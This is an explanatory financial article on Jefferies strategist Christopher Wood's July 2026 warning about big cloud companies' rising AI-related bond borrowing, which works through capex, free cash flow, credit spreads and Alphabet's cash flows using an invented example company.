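# The Jefferies warning of July 2026 on Big Tech's AI debt

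## What do capital spending, free cash flow and credit spread mean?

In July 2026 the investment bank Jefferies warned that the largest cloud computing companies were borrowing more and more to pay for artificial intelligence (AI). In its newsletter, GREED & fear, the bank put their bond sales so far that year at $194 billion and expected investors to question more closely what the spending would earn, according to *AI Investment Boom Faces Rising Credit Risks* (2026), a report by the Indian news agency ANI.

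Investors call these companies hyperscalers because they run data centres on the largest scale. The term usually covers Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet (Google's parent) and Meta (Facebook's owner), and often the software company Oracle.

### Paying for a data centre

*Financing the AI boom* (Aldasoro, Doerr and Rees, 2026), a bulletin of the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), uses the rule of thumb that the building accounts for a quarter of a data centre's cost and the equipment inside it for three quarters. Both count as capital expenditure, or capex, which is money a company spends on assets it will use for years. Wages and electricity are running costs, which are subtracted before capex when calculating free cash flow.

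What a business takes in from customers, less those running costs, interest and taxes, is roughly its operating cash flow. Subtract capex and the remainder is free cash flow, which the company can save, use to repay debt or hand to its shareholders. An invented company, Norland Cloud, shows how quickly the remainder can vanish:

| $ billion | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operating cash flow | 100 | 120 | 140 |
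| Capex | 40 | 120 | 170 |
| Free cash flow | 60 | 0 | −30 |

Norland's business grows every year, but its free cash flow is negative by year 3. Suppose it also pays shareholders $20 billion a year. It saves $40 billion in year 1 and spends $20 billion of that in year 2. In year 3 it needs $50 billion but has $20 billion left, so it must raise the other $30 billion from outside the company.

The numbers in the first two columns are close to real ones. The Swiss bank UBS estimated that hyperscalers' capital spending would take close to 100% of their operating cash flow in 2026, compared with a ten-year average of 40%, according to the business site Quartz.

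Some statements about cash flow sound worse than they are. Aldasoro and his co-authors observe that free cash flow at these companies has lately been smaller than capex. By their definition of free cash flow, that happens as soon as capex passes half of operating cash flow, when a company may still have plenty of cash left over. The Fortune article *Big 5 AI 'hyperscalers' have quadrupled their use of debt* (Edwards, 2025) states in its headline that the companies borrow "to fund operations", but notes that all five generate more than enough cash to cover their operations. The borrowing helps to pay for construction and equipment.

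Profit also differs from free cash flow. If everything Norland buys in year 3 lasts five years, it deducts only a fifth of the $170 billion cost, or $34 billion, from profit in each of those years, even though it pays the full amount at once. A company that is building heavily can therefore report healthy profits while its bank balance shrinks.

Capex totals also depend on what they include. The data company FactSet (2026) expected the five companies to spend more than $690 billion in cash during their 2026 financial years, which end in different months. The companies' own guidance for the calendar year came to almost $800 billion, because it included some leased equipment and customers' prepayments.

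When its own cash runs short, a company has three main ways to fill the gap:

- **Debt.** The company sells bonds or takes out loans, pays interest and returns the money on a fixed date. Its shareholders keep all of the gain if the data centre does well, but the interest falls due even if it does badly.
- **New shares.** Nobody has to be repaid, but each existing share becomes a smaller slice of the company. Alphabet priced an $84.75 billion share sale in June 2026. By FactSet's account, $40 billion of that was mainly to cover taxes on employees' share awards, which left $44.75 billion for general purposes such as AI capex.
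- **Leases.** Somebody else builds the data centre, and the hyperscaler signs up to pay rent for years. BIS's *Financing the AI infrastructure boom* (2026) describes a common version, in which a separate company owns the site, borrows most of the money from private lenders and repays them out of the hyperscaler's rent.

Bonds have been the hyperscalers' main source of outside funding, according to the BIS, and most of the bonds they sold in 2025 run for more than five years.

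### How a company sells a bond

Before a bond sale, agencies such as S&P and Moody's give the borrower a credit rating, a grade for how likely it is to repay. S&P's scale starts at AAA and descends through AA, A and BBB, with plus and minus signs for the steps between. Ratings of BBB- or higher (Baa3 in Moody's notation) are investment grade, which means the agency considers default unlikely. Bonds rated lower are called high-yield or junk bonds.

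The sale usually takes one day. Suppose Norland wants to borrow $10 billion for ten years. US government bonds of that length yield 4%, and Norland's existing bonds yield 4.9%. In the morning, the banks running the sale, called underwriters, propose a yield 1.25 percentage points above the government's. Insurers and fund managers reply with the amounts they would buy, and the banks enter these in an order book, which soon reaches $40 billion. With that much demand, the banks can cut the margin to 1 percentage point. Some investors drop out, but $30 billion of orders remain, and Norland sells its bonds at a yield of 5%.

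A basis point is one hundredth of a percentage point, so the banks in the example opened at 125 basis points and closed at 100. Those 100 basis points are the credit spread, the extra yield that investors want for lending to Norland instead of to the government. Norland paid 10 basis points more than its existing bonds yield. This extra yield, called the new-issue concession, encourages investors to take a large new bond all at once, and it costs Norland $10 million a year. The cover ratio is orders divided by the amount sold, which is three in this case.

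Real bond sales follow the same pattern. Hotchkiss, Wang and Zhao (2026), in *Demand Elasticity in the Primary Market for Corporate Bonds*, studied 2,955 investment-grade bonds sold between October 2019 and December 2023. On average, the underwriters first proposed a spread of 159 basis points and settled at 134. Orders peaked at 4.4 times the amount on offer, then fell by about 19% as the spread came down.

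A high cover ratio is therefore normal, and on its own it is weak evidence of enthusiasm for a particular borrower. Siani (2022), in *Raising Bond Capital in Segmented Markets*, found that order books regularly reach two to three times the amount for sale. Orders are not binding, although investors have reason to be truthful because they will deal with the same banks again. The ratio also depends on when the orders are counted. For Amazon's bond sale of March 2026, Tracy (2026) of Reuters reported orders of nearly four times the amount sold, while FactSet reported 3.2 times. One figure may be the order book's peak and the other its final size.

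Siani measures a bond's concession as the gap between the spread at which it is sold and the spread at which it trades by the end of its first day. The average gap is 8 basis points, but it grew to 30 during the COVID-19 crisis and 55 in the financial crisis of 2008–2009. *Mega-issuance and the AI arms race* (Ware, Donahue and Talaga, 2025), written for the asset manager Janus Henderson, reports that Alphabet and Meta paid 10 to 15 basis points more in autumn 2025 than their existing debt yielded. The two measures differ, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that those concessions were somewhat above average and well below the levels of either crisis.

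### Why a bond loses value when its yield rises

Norland's bond pays a fixed $50 a year on each $1,000, and the $1,000 itself after ten years. Suppose that soon after the sale investors become nervous and want 6% to lend to Norland. Nobody will now pay $1,000 for $50 a year, because the same money would earn $60 on a new bond. The price of the old one has to fall until its fixed payments work out at 6% for the buyer, and that happens at about $926:

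$$\frac{50}{1.06} + \frac{50}{1.06^2} + \dots + \frac{1{,}050}{1.06^{10}} \approx 926$$

An investor who sells then loses $74, but one who holds the bond to maturity gets every promised payment unless Norland defaults. The SEC, the US securities regulator, makes the same point in its *Investor Bulletin* and adds that longer-term bonds generally carry more of this risk.

Bond investors usually see moves smaller than a full percentage point. Between 1 September and 14 November 2025, Oracle's spread widened by 48 basis points (0.48 percentage points), according to the Bank of America research that Edwards quotes. A move of that size would lower the price of Norland's $1,000 bond by about $36.

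The yield can also rise for reasons unrelated to Norland. If the government's yield rose from 4% to 5% and the spread stayed at 100 basis points, the bond's price would fall to the same $926. This is why people look at a company's spread to see what lenders think of it. A wider spread raises the interest a company pays on new borrowing but not on fixed-rate bonds it has already sold, so it matters most to a company that plans to borrow every year.

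A second gauge is the credit default swap, or CDS, which works much like insurance on a bond. At a price of 100 basis points, a lender pays $100,000 a year to protect $10 million of Norland's debt, and the seller of the swap covers the loss if Norland defaults. The price rises when more people want protection. Buyers may fear a default, or they may be banks or funds that have just taken on a lot of one company's debt and want protection as a routine precaution. The BIS attributed the rise in hyperscalers' CDS prices to both the volume of new debt and doubts about what the projects would earn.

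### The four and the five

"The hyperscalers" can mean four companies (Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet and Meta) or five, with Oracle added. Oracle is a much weaker borrower than the others. Ware and his co-authors noted in November 2025 that each of the four was rated AA- or higher, and Microsoft holds the top grade, AAA. S&P cut Oracle from BBB to BBB- on 9 July 2026, two weeks before the ANI report, and one more step down would put its bonds in S&P's junk range. FactSet attributes Oracle's growing debt to its contracts to build computing capacity for OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. Quartz reports that Bank of America expected Oracle's free cash flow to stay negative until 2029.

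A total for the five therefore combines companies that could slow their spending and rely on their own cash with one that has to borrow to meet its commitments. Jefferies also uses different groups for different figures. Its capex estimates cover four companies, including Meta but not Oracle, while its figure for signed customer contracts covers Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet and Oracle. Some late-2026 figures cover six companies because S&P has added the rocket and AI company SpaceX, according to 徐 (2026), in *当科技巨头成为“影子银行”*, an article in the Chinese business daily Yicai.

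### From cash to bonds

Aldasoro and his co-authors show that until recently the five hyperscalers carried much less debt, relative to their assets, than other American companies, and paid for investment with money from their profitable businesses. They sold bonds irregularly. Ware and his co-authors count $43 billion in 2020 and $13 billion in 2023.

That changed in September 2025, when Oracle sold $18 billion of bonds. Meta followed in October with $30 billion, then the largest investment-grade bond sale not made to fund an acquisition. It had started that month with $29 billion of corporate debt. In November Alphabet sold $17.5 billion in the United States and €6.5 billion in Europe, which raised the debt on its balance sheet by nearly 70%. Amazon sold $15 billion the same month. Microsoft did not join them, and Bank of America thought it had the least need of outside money relative to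 its capex, according to *Hyperscaler bond spreads widen as tech giants issue $121bn in debt* (2025), an Investing.com report.

By mid-November 2025, Bank of America had counted $121 billion of borrowing by the five companies that year, compared with an average of $28 billion a year in 2020–2024. In January 2026 the bank gave the same figure as the total for all of 2025. It includes $27 billion that a separate company borrowed to build a data centre for Meta in Louisiana, debt that does not appear on Meta's balance sheet. Without that deal, the total is $94 billion, a little over three times the earlier average instead of more than four.

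The five companies' borrowing in 2025 was less unusual as a share of the whole market. The fund manager Vanguard estimates that they sold about 6% of all US investment-grade bonds that year, up from about 2% in 2023 and 2024 but no more than their share in 2022.

New debt rose from 9% of the five companies' capex in their 2024 financial years to 32% in the twelve months to mid-2026, according to FactSet. Forecasters underestimated the increase. In November 2025 Yuri Seliger, the Bank of America strategist behind the $121 billion count, expected the five to sell about another $100 billion of debt in 2026. The figure Jefferies cited in July was already almost twice that.

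## What did Jefferies warn of in July 2026, and who wrote it?

Christopher Wood, Jefferies' global head of equity strategy, gave the warning in GREED & fear, his weekly newsletter. Jefferies sends it to its clients, so the public knows the July note through press reports. ANI covered the note on 24 July, and two other Indian outlets published further quotations on 28 July.

### The July note

According to ANI's *AI Investment Boom Faces Rising Credit Risks*, Wood's argument starts from the claim that hyperscalers now pay for a growing share of their AI spending with debt instead of cash. FactSet's figures support this, though debt still covered only about a third of the five companies' capex.

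Wood measured this change by the hyperscalers' $194 billion of investment-grade debt. He added that this debt made them the largest issuer in the US investment-grade market, a comparison that treats several companies as one borrower.

He also pointed out that credit spreads had widened for Amazon, Alphabet and Meta. ANI doesn't say by how much, but by October Wood put the widening at 13 to 16 basis points since early June. On a new $10 billion bond, 15 basis points cost the borrower an extra $15 million a year. That is a small sum for any of these companies, so the widening is useful mainly as a sign of lenders' mood.

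The note also discussed remaining performance obligations (RPO), which are revenue that customers have contracted for but the company has not yet earned. RPO at Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet and Oracle reached about $2.1 trillion at the end of March 2026, up 184% from an implied level of roughly $740 billion a year earlier. Investors had mostly taken these contracts as proof that customers wanted the new data centres. Wood suggested that they might now also look at the credit risk, since the companies will collect this revenue only if their customers can pay.

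Alphabet had just raised its 2026 capex guidance by $15 billion, and Microsoft, Amazon and Meta were about to report their results. Wood wrote that investors had begun to question what the spending would earn, and that their doubts "could well intensify" as the results came out. The forecast is cautious and gives no number, so almost any outcome short of general enthusiasm would fit it.

Wood still regarded AI as a long-term growth theme and expected demand for computing power to keep rising, even if investors became choosier about the pace and financing of the spending. He said it was uncertain which hyperscalers would make money from AI in the long run, which does not rule out that some would.

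The reports of 28 July make the note sound much harsher. Open Magazine's *US AI Boom Risks 'Massive Capital Destruction' as China Gains Edge* (2026) quotes Wood's base case, the outcome he thinks most likely, as "massive capital destruction in the US", with cheaper Chinese models taking market share. This is probably the same note ANI covered four days earlier, because the capex estimates are identical and in both accounts investors are still waiting for news from Microsoft, Amazon and Meta. The later reports emphasised China rather than the credit risk that ANI had emphasised.

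None of these reports forecasts that a hyperscaler will default. Capital destruction means a company spends more on an investment than it ever earns back. Suppose Norland Cloud, the invented company from the previous section, spends $170 billion on data centres that bring in only $100 billion over their lives. Its shareholders lose $70 billion, but its bondholders still receive every payment if the rest of the business produces enough cash.

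### Christopher Wood and GREED & fear

Wood works for Jefferies in Hong Kong and writes about markets worldwide. In his newsletter, GREED & fear, he uses the newsletter's name instead of "I". A note from June 2026, for example, introduces an opinion about a Chinese AI model with "GREED & fear is no expert". Press reports therefore attribute the same sentence sometimes to Wood, sometimes to the newsletter and sometimes to Jefferies.

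Wood advises investors to own "the picks and shovels of AI", Austin (2025) reported in the Fortune article *Jefferies' Chris Wood called Japan's crash and the U.S. housing bubble*. The phrase comes from the gold rushes, when people who sold tools could make money whether or not the miners found gold. In AI, the tool sellers are the makers of chips and other data centre equipment. They earn revenue from a hyperscaler's capex as soon as they deliver, while the hyperscaler waits years to find out whether the purchase is profitable. Wood told Fortune's audience that it was "completely unclear to me who's going to monetize" the spending.

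He thinks the companies keep spending partly because they fear a rival's AI will take their business. For years each dominated its own market and needed few physical assets. He says they now all compete in a single market that requires a lot of physical assets.

Wood uses his judgment in applying this advice to the model portfolios he runs for the newsletter. By November 2025 he had sold his Nvidia shares because their fivefold gain already reflected extraordinary expectations. In June 2026 he added two memory chip makers, SK Hynix and Kioxia, to his global portfolio at 4% each and increased his holding of Samsung Electronics, according to *Jefferies: AI Malinvestment Risk Ends Tech Rally* (2026), another ANI report.

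Warning of a bust is somewhat at odds with buying the suppliers' shares. If hyperscalers stop spending, chip makers lose their best customers, so an owner of their shares has to sell before that happens. The risk became visible within weeks, when South Korea's main share index fell by nearly 11% on 28 July. Samsung and SK Hynix were among the biggest losers, according to a report on Wood's warning by the Indian news agency IANS (2026).

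### A strategist's opinion and a credit rating

A credit rating concerns a single borrower and affects who can buy its bonds, because many funds are allowed to hold only investment-grade bonds. A strategist such as Wood advises investors on which countries, industries and types of asset to own. His note does not change any company's rating. It considers whether shareholders will earn enough on the money the companies spend, which is a wider question than repayment.

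Jefferies also employs analysts who recommend buying, holding or selling individual companies' shares, and they were much more optimistic about Microsoft than Wood was. In July they rated the shares "Buy" with a target price of $575, according to *JEFFERIES stuft MICROSOFT CORP auf 'Buy'* (2026), a notice from the German news agency dpa-AFX. They raised the target to $650 in October, citing continued demand for AI, and kept it there in early November even though they thought excitement about AI had cooled. Later that month, after meetings at Microsoft's Ignite conference, they judged that the company could withstand a slowdown in AI spending and gain market share, according to Proactive's *Microsoft well positioned to weather AI slowdown, says Jefferies after Ignite meetings* (2026).

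The two views can both be right. Microsoft has the highest credit rating of the hyperscalers and took no part in the bond sales of autumn 2025, so a warning about debt applies to it least. A company can also gain from a bust if its competitors suffer more. But the recommendation shows that the bank has no single view of AI spending, and that a "Jefferies warns" headline refers to Wood's view.

### How the argument developed

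The July note continued an argument Wood had been making for at least ten months. In September 2025 he warned that the spending race could end in a "massive overinvestment bust", according to Motilal Oswal's *Jefferies analyst warns of AI stock market bubble* (2025). He focused then on the amount of spending and treated debt as a side issue.

In January 2026, Wood calculated that AI-related investment had supplied 44% of US economic growth in the first three quarters of 2025, so a collapse would do damage well beyond the technology industry. ANI's *AI investment collapse could make US economy vulnerable* (2026) also reports a comparison with the telecoms boom of the 1990s. After that boom collapsed, cheap fibre-optic capacity helped online shopping grow, and cheap AI computing might have a similar effect. But fibre lasts about 25 years, while Wood estimated that AI chips last three or four,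 so demand would have much less time to catch up.

Borrowing became central to Wood's argument in February. He said he had avoided calling AI a bubble for three years because companies had paid for most of the capex with cash, but that this was now changing. *AI Capex Returns Questioned as Big Tech Leadership Weakens*, ANI's account of the note, shows that his main worry then was private credit, meaning loans from investment funds instead of banks or the bond market. AI-related companies already owed more than $200 billion in such loans. He also doubted that the boom in data centre securitisation, in which lenders package loans or rents into bonds, would end well. He was not yet focused on the large hyperscalers' own bonds.

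According to *US AI spending peak may arrive this year, Jefferies warns*, a summary of an Investing.com story, Wood suggested in the spring that AI capex might peak in 2026 because investors were examining returns more closely and companies relied more on debt. A note reported on 1 May, "The mother of all capex cycles", put the four hyperscalers' capex at 41% of operating cash flow in 2023 and a projected 92% in 2026. *Tech Giants' $700B AI Bet Faces Uncertain Returns* quotes Wood's prediction that AI would come to resemble "the capex-intensive airline industry". Airlines must keep buying expensive aircraft, and competition holds down what they earn from them. Internet companies such as Google and Facebook, by contrast, had grown with modest investment and few serious rivals.

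In May Wood thought the cycle might end if either the hyperscalers or their investors suddenly realised they had overinvested. On 27 June ANI reported that he saw "zero sign of AI capex slowing" and thought the greatest danger was a sudden loss of faith among investors, who might then refuse further funding. He thought circular deals, such as Nvidia financing OpenAI, which in turn buys Nvidia's chips, would make the damage worse.

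He made the point more directly a week later, when the Tribune's *AI capex cycle likely to end with market pushback, not spending cuts* reported his argument that markets would act before the companies did. The report contains the phrase "massive capital destruction", more than three weeks before it reached the headlines. It also states that the four hyperscalers had sold $144 billion of bonds so far in 2026, compared with $83 billion in all of 2025.

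The note of 10 July, "AI fatigue and rotation", was milder. Shares linked to AI had been falling, and some investors were moving into cheaper companies outside the AI boom. Wood called such corrections "both natural and healthy" and expected suppliers to keep benefiting as long as the spending race continued, according to *Are the markets witnessing 'AI fatigue'?* (2026), an article on ChinaTechNews.com. He called the results season starting on 22 July the "next stress test". The July warning, published just after Alphabet's results, was his first assessment of that season.

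By October Wood had gone further. In his quarterly report he compared the data-centre contracts with the mortgage lending that preceded the 2008 crisis, because about half of the RPO depended on two loss-making customers, OpenAI and Anthropic. 龙 (2026), in *Jefferies警告"2008时刻"*, an article on the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, reports a second new criticism, about the quality of profits. The four hyperscalers' annual profits had risen by $222 billion to $581 billion in the year to June 2026, while non-operating income, which consists largely of paper gains on stakes in private companies, had risen by $224 billion. On those figures, the whole increase came from outside the companies' normal business.

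Wood also became more specific about where trouble would first appear. He expected a major "reset" in the not too distant future and thought its timing would depend more on credit markets than on share prices. He therefore thought investors should watch the spreads of AI-related borrowers for signs that lenders were becoming unwilling to fund capex. A follow-up note came on 5 November. According to 新浪财经's *杰富瑞：AI资本开支或于今年见顶，信用市场发出警告* (2026), a news item from the Chinese portal Sina, bond spreads and CDS prices had recently widened markedly. Its headline repeats that capex might peak in 2026.

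In all these notes, Wood advised owning the suppliers and not the hyperscalers, advice that 龙 traces back to 2023. He also remained doubtful about returns. The points he added over the year were mostly about outside money, first from private lenders, then from bond buyers, and finally from customers who themselves depend on investors' patience.

### Wood's forecasting record

Austin credits Wood with identifying the dotcom boom, Japan's credit bubble and the US housing bubble before many of his contemporaries. These calls would be impressive, but the article gives no dates for them and mentions no failures. Fortune also organised the conference that the article covers, and Wood was a speaker there. The article is fair evidence that he can recognise a bubble, but it gives little indication of how often he sees one that isn't there.

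His AI notes are easier to check. The advice to own suppliers did well for a long time. By July 2026 the combined value of the Korean and Taiwanese stock markets, where many of the suppliers are listed, had roughly tripled since the start of 2023, from $3.2 trillion to $9.8 trillion. Avoiding the hyperscalers was more costly, because the four companies' shares rose 180% over the same period and beat the S&P 500, the main index of large US companies, by 44%. An investor who held only suppliers would probably have done at least as well, but one who sold the hyperscalers to buy the rest of the index would have done worse.

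Wood was right about the shift to debt. In February he identified borrowing as the new source of danger, and in October he reported that the five companies had sold $229 billion of bonds so far in 2026, compared with $108 billion in all of 2025.

Wood's timing is harder to judge, because he has given different accounts of when investors began to question returns. In January he predicted that they would start by the middle of the year, and in the July note he wrote that the questioning "has now begun", which seems to fit the prediction. But he had also seen signs of it at the end of 2025, and in February he wrote that the trend "has only just started". He called timing "the key issue" in the July note, and in November 2025 he regarded a bust as almost inevitable but did not claim to know when it would come.

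Wood was more clearly early in his February note, where his base case was that Big Tech's leadership of the US stock market was breaking down. The four hyperscalers' shares nevertheless recovered to a high relative to the S&P 500 in early May. They then lagged the index by about 10% over the next two months, which was closer to his prediction.

His most testable forecast is that AI capex may peak in 2026. The estimates in his own notes have moved steadily against it:

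| Note | Four hyperscalers' capex in 2026 ($ billion) | In 2027 ($ billion) | Implied growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 May | 700 | 800 | 14% |
| July | 695 | 870 | 25% |
| October | 723 | 993 | 37% |
| 5 November | not reported | 1,040 | – |

For 2026 to be the peak, spending in 2027 would have to fall below about $723 billion, 30% less than analysts expected in November. Analysts have recently underestimated spending. Goldman Sachs found that their estimates at the start of both 2024 and 2025 implied growth of about 20%, but actual growth exceeded 50% in both years. They seem to have underestimated 2026 as well. In January Wood cited a forecast of $480 billion for the four companies' AI-related spending that year, although that figure may have excluded some other capex.

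Wood knows these numbers and doubts them. In October he asked whether the four companies were really going to spend $993 billion in 2027. He could still be right despite the rising estimates, because analysts rely heavily on what companies say they plan to spend. If investors suddenly refused to fund those plans, the estimates would probably be slow to reflect it. But his forecast requires a sharp reversal, since slower growth would still leave spending higher in 2027 than in 2026.

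## Why are companies with so much cash borrowing?

On 22 July 2026, two days before ANI's report on the Jefferies note, Alphabet (2026) announced second-quarter revenue of $119.8 billion, up 24% from a year earlier. Operating income, the profit from its normal business, rose 30%. But its free cash flow was negative for the first time in its 22 years as a public company, according to Semafor's *Alphabet’s free cash flow turns negative* (2026).

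On its results call, Alphabet (2026) reported operating cash flow of $39.1 billion and capex of $44.9 billion. In billions of dollars, free cash flow was therefore:

$$39.1 - 44.9 = -5.8$$

Alphabet's free cash flow was −$5.855 billion in the second quarter of 2026, BTW Media reported. It had been $5.3 billion a year earlier and $10.1 billion in the first quarter of 2026, according to Fierce Network's *Google Cloud surges, but Alphabet’s AI capex problem grows*. Free cash flow turned negative because capital expenditure doubled in a year, while operating cash flow grew by about 40%.

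Alphabet also raised its forecast of 2026 capex by $15 billion, to $195–205 billion. Anat Ashkenazi, its chief financial officer, said this was mainly because new capacity was arriving sooner than planned. The company had spent $80.6 billion in the first half, so the forecast implied another $114–124 billion in the second. Ashkenazi expected free cash flow to "remain under pressure".

Alphabet held $242.5 billion in cash and securities at the end of June, enough to cover a $5.9 billion shortfall about 40 times. Yet it had borrowed $56.2 billion and sold $49.6 billion of new shares since January.

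### What Alphabet did with the money

Alphabet's *Form 10-Q* (2026), the quarterly report it files with the SEC, makes it possible to follow the cash through the first half of the year:

| Money in | $ billion | Money out | $ billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operating cash flow | 84.9 | Capex | 80.6 |
| New debt minus repayments | 51.0 | Acquisitions | 33.7 |
| New shares | 49.6 | Stakes in private companies, minus sales | 20.4 |
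| Sales of stakes in its own subsidiaries | 3.8 | Taxes on employees' share awards | 12.1 |
| | | Dividends | 5.2 |
| | | Other | 2.2 |
| | | Added to cash and securities | 35.0 |

Over the full six months, Alphabet's operating cash flow exceeded its capex by $4.3 billion, so capex alone would not have required outside money. But Alphabet also bought the cybersecurity company Wiz for $29.5 billion and the energy company Intersect for $5.9 billion. It spent $22.1 billion on stakes in private companies, compared with $2.3 billion in the first half of 2025, and promised one company up to $20 billion more if that company meets certain targets by 2030. With taxes and dividends included, Alphabet was about $65 billion short. It raised $100 billion from lenders and shareholders and kept the remaining $35 billion.

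Without borrowing, Alphabet would have had to use up about half of the $126.8 billion in cash and securities it held at the start of the year, forgo the acquisitions and most of the stakes, or build fewer data centres. The borrowed money went into the same accounts as its other cash, so we can't say whether it paid for data centres or for Wiz.

Alphabet had already stopped using spare cash to buy back its own shares. It spent $28.3 billion on buybacks in the first half of 2025 and nothing in the first half of 2026, although its board had authorised another $69.5 billion. It kept paying dividends and raised the quarterly payment by 5% in April. Companies can usually pause buybacks without much damage, but investors tend to take a dividend cut as a sign of distress. Alphabet's dividend is also small, at about 6% of its operating cash flow in the first half of 2026.

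### Why it did not spend its savings

Alphabet could not easily spend all of the $242.5 billion. That total includes $87.1 billion of shares in other companies, and their value can fall quickly. Alphabet recorded a loss of $8.7 billion on its equity investments in the third quarter. It would also owe tax on the gains if it sold shares that have risen in value. Such gains add to its deferred tax liability, which grew from $0.9 billion to $22.8 billion in six months.

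Without the shares, Alphabet had about $155 billion. That is less than the $200.7 billion of purchase commitments it classed as short-term, which normally means due within a year. Its purchase commitments totalled $811 billion, mostly for data centre equipment and parts for products it sells. *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the total had reached $1.08 trillion by the end of September. Alphabet also owed $29.1 billion for buildings and equipment it had received, and it had set aside $17.4 billion for fines and settlements, mainly in the European Union.

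Alphabet will pay most of these bills from future income, since its operating cash flow was $185.7 billion in the year to June. The reserve protects it if that income falls short or if investors stop lending. Alphabet's July filing changed the list of risks from its annual report, including by warning that difficulty raising money could harm its strategy. Wood also fears that investors will suddenly refuse to fund more AI spending. A company that borrows before it needs the money can keep building for a while if that happens.

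This protection costs little. Norland Cloud, the invented company from the first section, pays 5% on its $10 billion bond. If it puts the money into government bonds that yield 4%, it loses 1%, or $100 million a year, and has $10 billion ready for an emergency. Alphabet did better overall, because it had more savings than debt. In the second quarter it earned $1.43 billion in interest and recorded $1.28 billion of interest expense. But the expense was only $0.26 billion a year earlier, so this advantage was disappearing fast.

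Alphabet's long-term debt more than doubled in the first half of 2026, from $46.5 billion to $98.2 billion. Ashkenazi said it had been about $16 billion a year before. The company borrowed in six currencies, which gave it access to lenders outside the United States. Some of its bonds have very long terms, including one due in 2126. These let Alphabet fix its interest rate for decades without having to refinance during the building programme.

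Refinancing is a smaller reason to borrow. Alphabet repaid $5.3 billion of debt in the first half. Microsoft, Oracle and Amazon must together repay $9.5 billion in the first half of 2027, according to *The $50 Billion Week and the Buildout's Debt Challenge* (Moltzen, 2026). That amount is small compared with what they are spending on data centres.

### The June share sale

Ashkenazi told analysts that Alphabet looks first to cash from operations, then to debt and then to new shares. The June sale, priced at $84.75 billion, was the largest ever by a listed company, according to FactSet. It had four parts:

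- **Ordinary shares** sold to the public at about $350 each, which brought in $20.5 billion after costs.
- **A private sale** of ordinary shares to Berkshire Hathaway, the investment company, for $10 billion.
- **Mandatory convertible preferred stock**, which brought in $19 billion. It pays a dividend of 6.25% a year, or about $1.2 billion in total, until it converts into ordinary shares.
- **An at-the-market programme**, under which Alphabet may sell up to $40 billion of shares gradually at the current market price. It had not sold any by the end of June.

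Alphabet therefore received about $50 billion in June, not $85 billion. The first three parts still raised about $5 billion more than the $44.75 billion expected at pricing. Banks that run large share sales usually have an option to buy extra shares, which would explain the difference.

The fourth part is mainly for taxes on employees' share awards. When employees receive shares, Alphabet withholds some of them and pays the tax in cash, which cost it about $12 billion in the first half. Selling new shares to raise that money leaves more of its operating cash flow for other uses. The programme therefore helps pay for data centres even if none of the proceeds go to builders or chip makers.

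Selling shares slightly reduced existing owners' claim on Alphabet's future profits. The sales to the public and to Berkshire added 86 million shares, about 0.7% of the existing total, and the preferred stock will add more when it converts. Alphabet never has to repay the money it raised this way. Ashkenazi said the purpose was to keep the balance sheet "resilient". FactSet adds that selling early protected Alphabet's credit rating and let it raise money before OpenAI and Anthropic, whose planned share sales might absorb much of the money investors have for AI.

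Ashkenazi had no plans for another share sale beyond the at-the-market programme. In the third quarter Alphabet raised $12.4 billion from new shares, presumably through that programme, and $28.7 billion from new bonds and other notes, according to *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit* (Rijo, 2026).

### The same sum for the group

In his note of 1 May, Wood estimated that Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet and Meta would together spend $700 billion on capex in 2026, or 92% of their operating cash flow. That implies operating cash flow of about $760 billion and free cash flow of about $60 billion. On those numbers, the four could have paid for all the capex they planned for the year without borrowing, but by early July they had sold $144 billion of bonds.

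The companies' combined cash flows up to then were also large enough to fund construction without debt. The four companies' combined free cash flow was $60 billion in the last quarter of 2025 and still $7 billion in the second quarter of 2026, according to the October note from Wood that 龙 describes. According to FactSet, whose figures also include Oracle, the five companies spent about $490 billion on capex in the year to May 2026 and took on new debt equal to 32% of that, or roughly $157 billion. Oracle needed outside money, but it raised only $43 billion of debt in its financial year to May. Most of the rest was borrowed by companies that together could cover their capex themselves.

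Until the summer, the four companies' combined operating cash flow covered their capex. But capex used up the cash that had previously paid for buybacks, acquisitions and savings, and the companies replaced some of it with debt. This weakens one reading of the Jefferies warning, that they were already unable to fund their data centres. They could have borrowed less by buying fewer companies, returning less to shareholders or keeping smaller reserves.

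In September, *Capex to Consume Nearly All Hyperscaler Operating Cash Flow in 2026* (Saxena, 2026) reported a London research firm's forecast that almost nothing would remain after capex. By late October, analysts expected the five companies' capex to exceed their operating cash flow in the 2026, 2027 and 2028 financial years. After the autumn results, the analysts raised their capex estimates for those three years by another $189 billion but their cash flow estimates by only $102 billion. These analyst estimates come from S&P Global Market Intelligence, as reported in *5.8万亿美元砸向AI！五大云厂商资本开支将耗尽经营现金流，2028年净债务预测翻倍* (2026), an article on the Chinese financial site 金融界.

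Companies have paid for most of the AI boom so far from operating cash flow instead of debt, which is why S&P's researchers still distinguish it from the dotcom boom. But if the new estimates are right, the five companies can no longer avoid outside funding just by stopping buybacks and acquisitions. They would have to draw on their savings or cut capex.

### Amazon, Oracle, Microsoft and Meta

Amazon's shortfall in the third quarter was almost four times as large as Alphabet's. The table uses the cash flows that Rijo and Moltzen took from company accounts:

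| Company and period | Operating cash flow ($ billion) | Capex ($ billion) | Free cash flow ($ billion) | Capex as % of operating cash flow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet, April–June 2026 | 39.1 | 44.9 | −5.9 | 115 |
| Alphabet, July–September 2026 | 42.3 | 51.4 | −9.1 | 121 |
| Amazon, July–September 2026 | 42.4 | 77.3 | −34.9 | 182 |
| Oracle, period not stated | 23.1 | 28.5 | −5.4 | 123 |

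Amazon and Alphabet generated almost the same amount of cash in the third quarter, but Amazon spent $26 billion more. Amazon's capex also includes warehouses and its delivery network, so not all of this was for AI. Even so, cutting optional spending such as buybacks would not have covered Amazon's shortfall, and it had to use savings or outside money to pay for what it built.

Alphabet's operating cash flow fell 13% from a year earlier even though its operating income rose 30%. Rijo traces most of the difference to working capital, the money tied up in things like unsold goods and unpaid customer bills. Changes in working capital used $17.4 billion in the quarter, whereas they had added $3.8 billion a year earlier. Without that outflow, Alphabet's free cash flow would have been about $8 billion.

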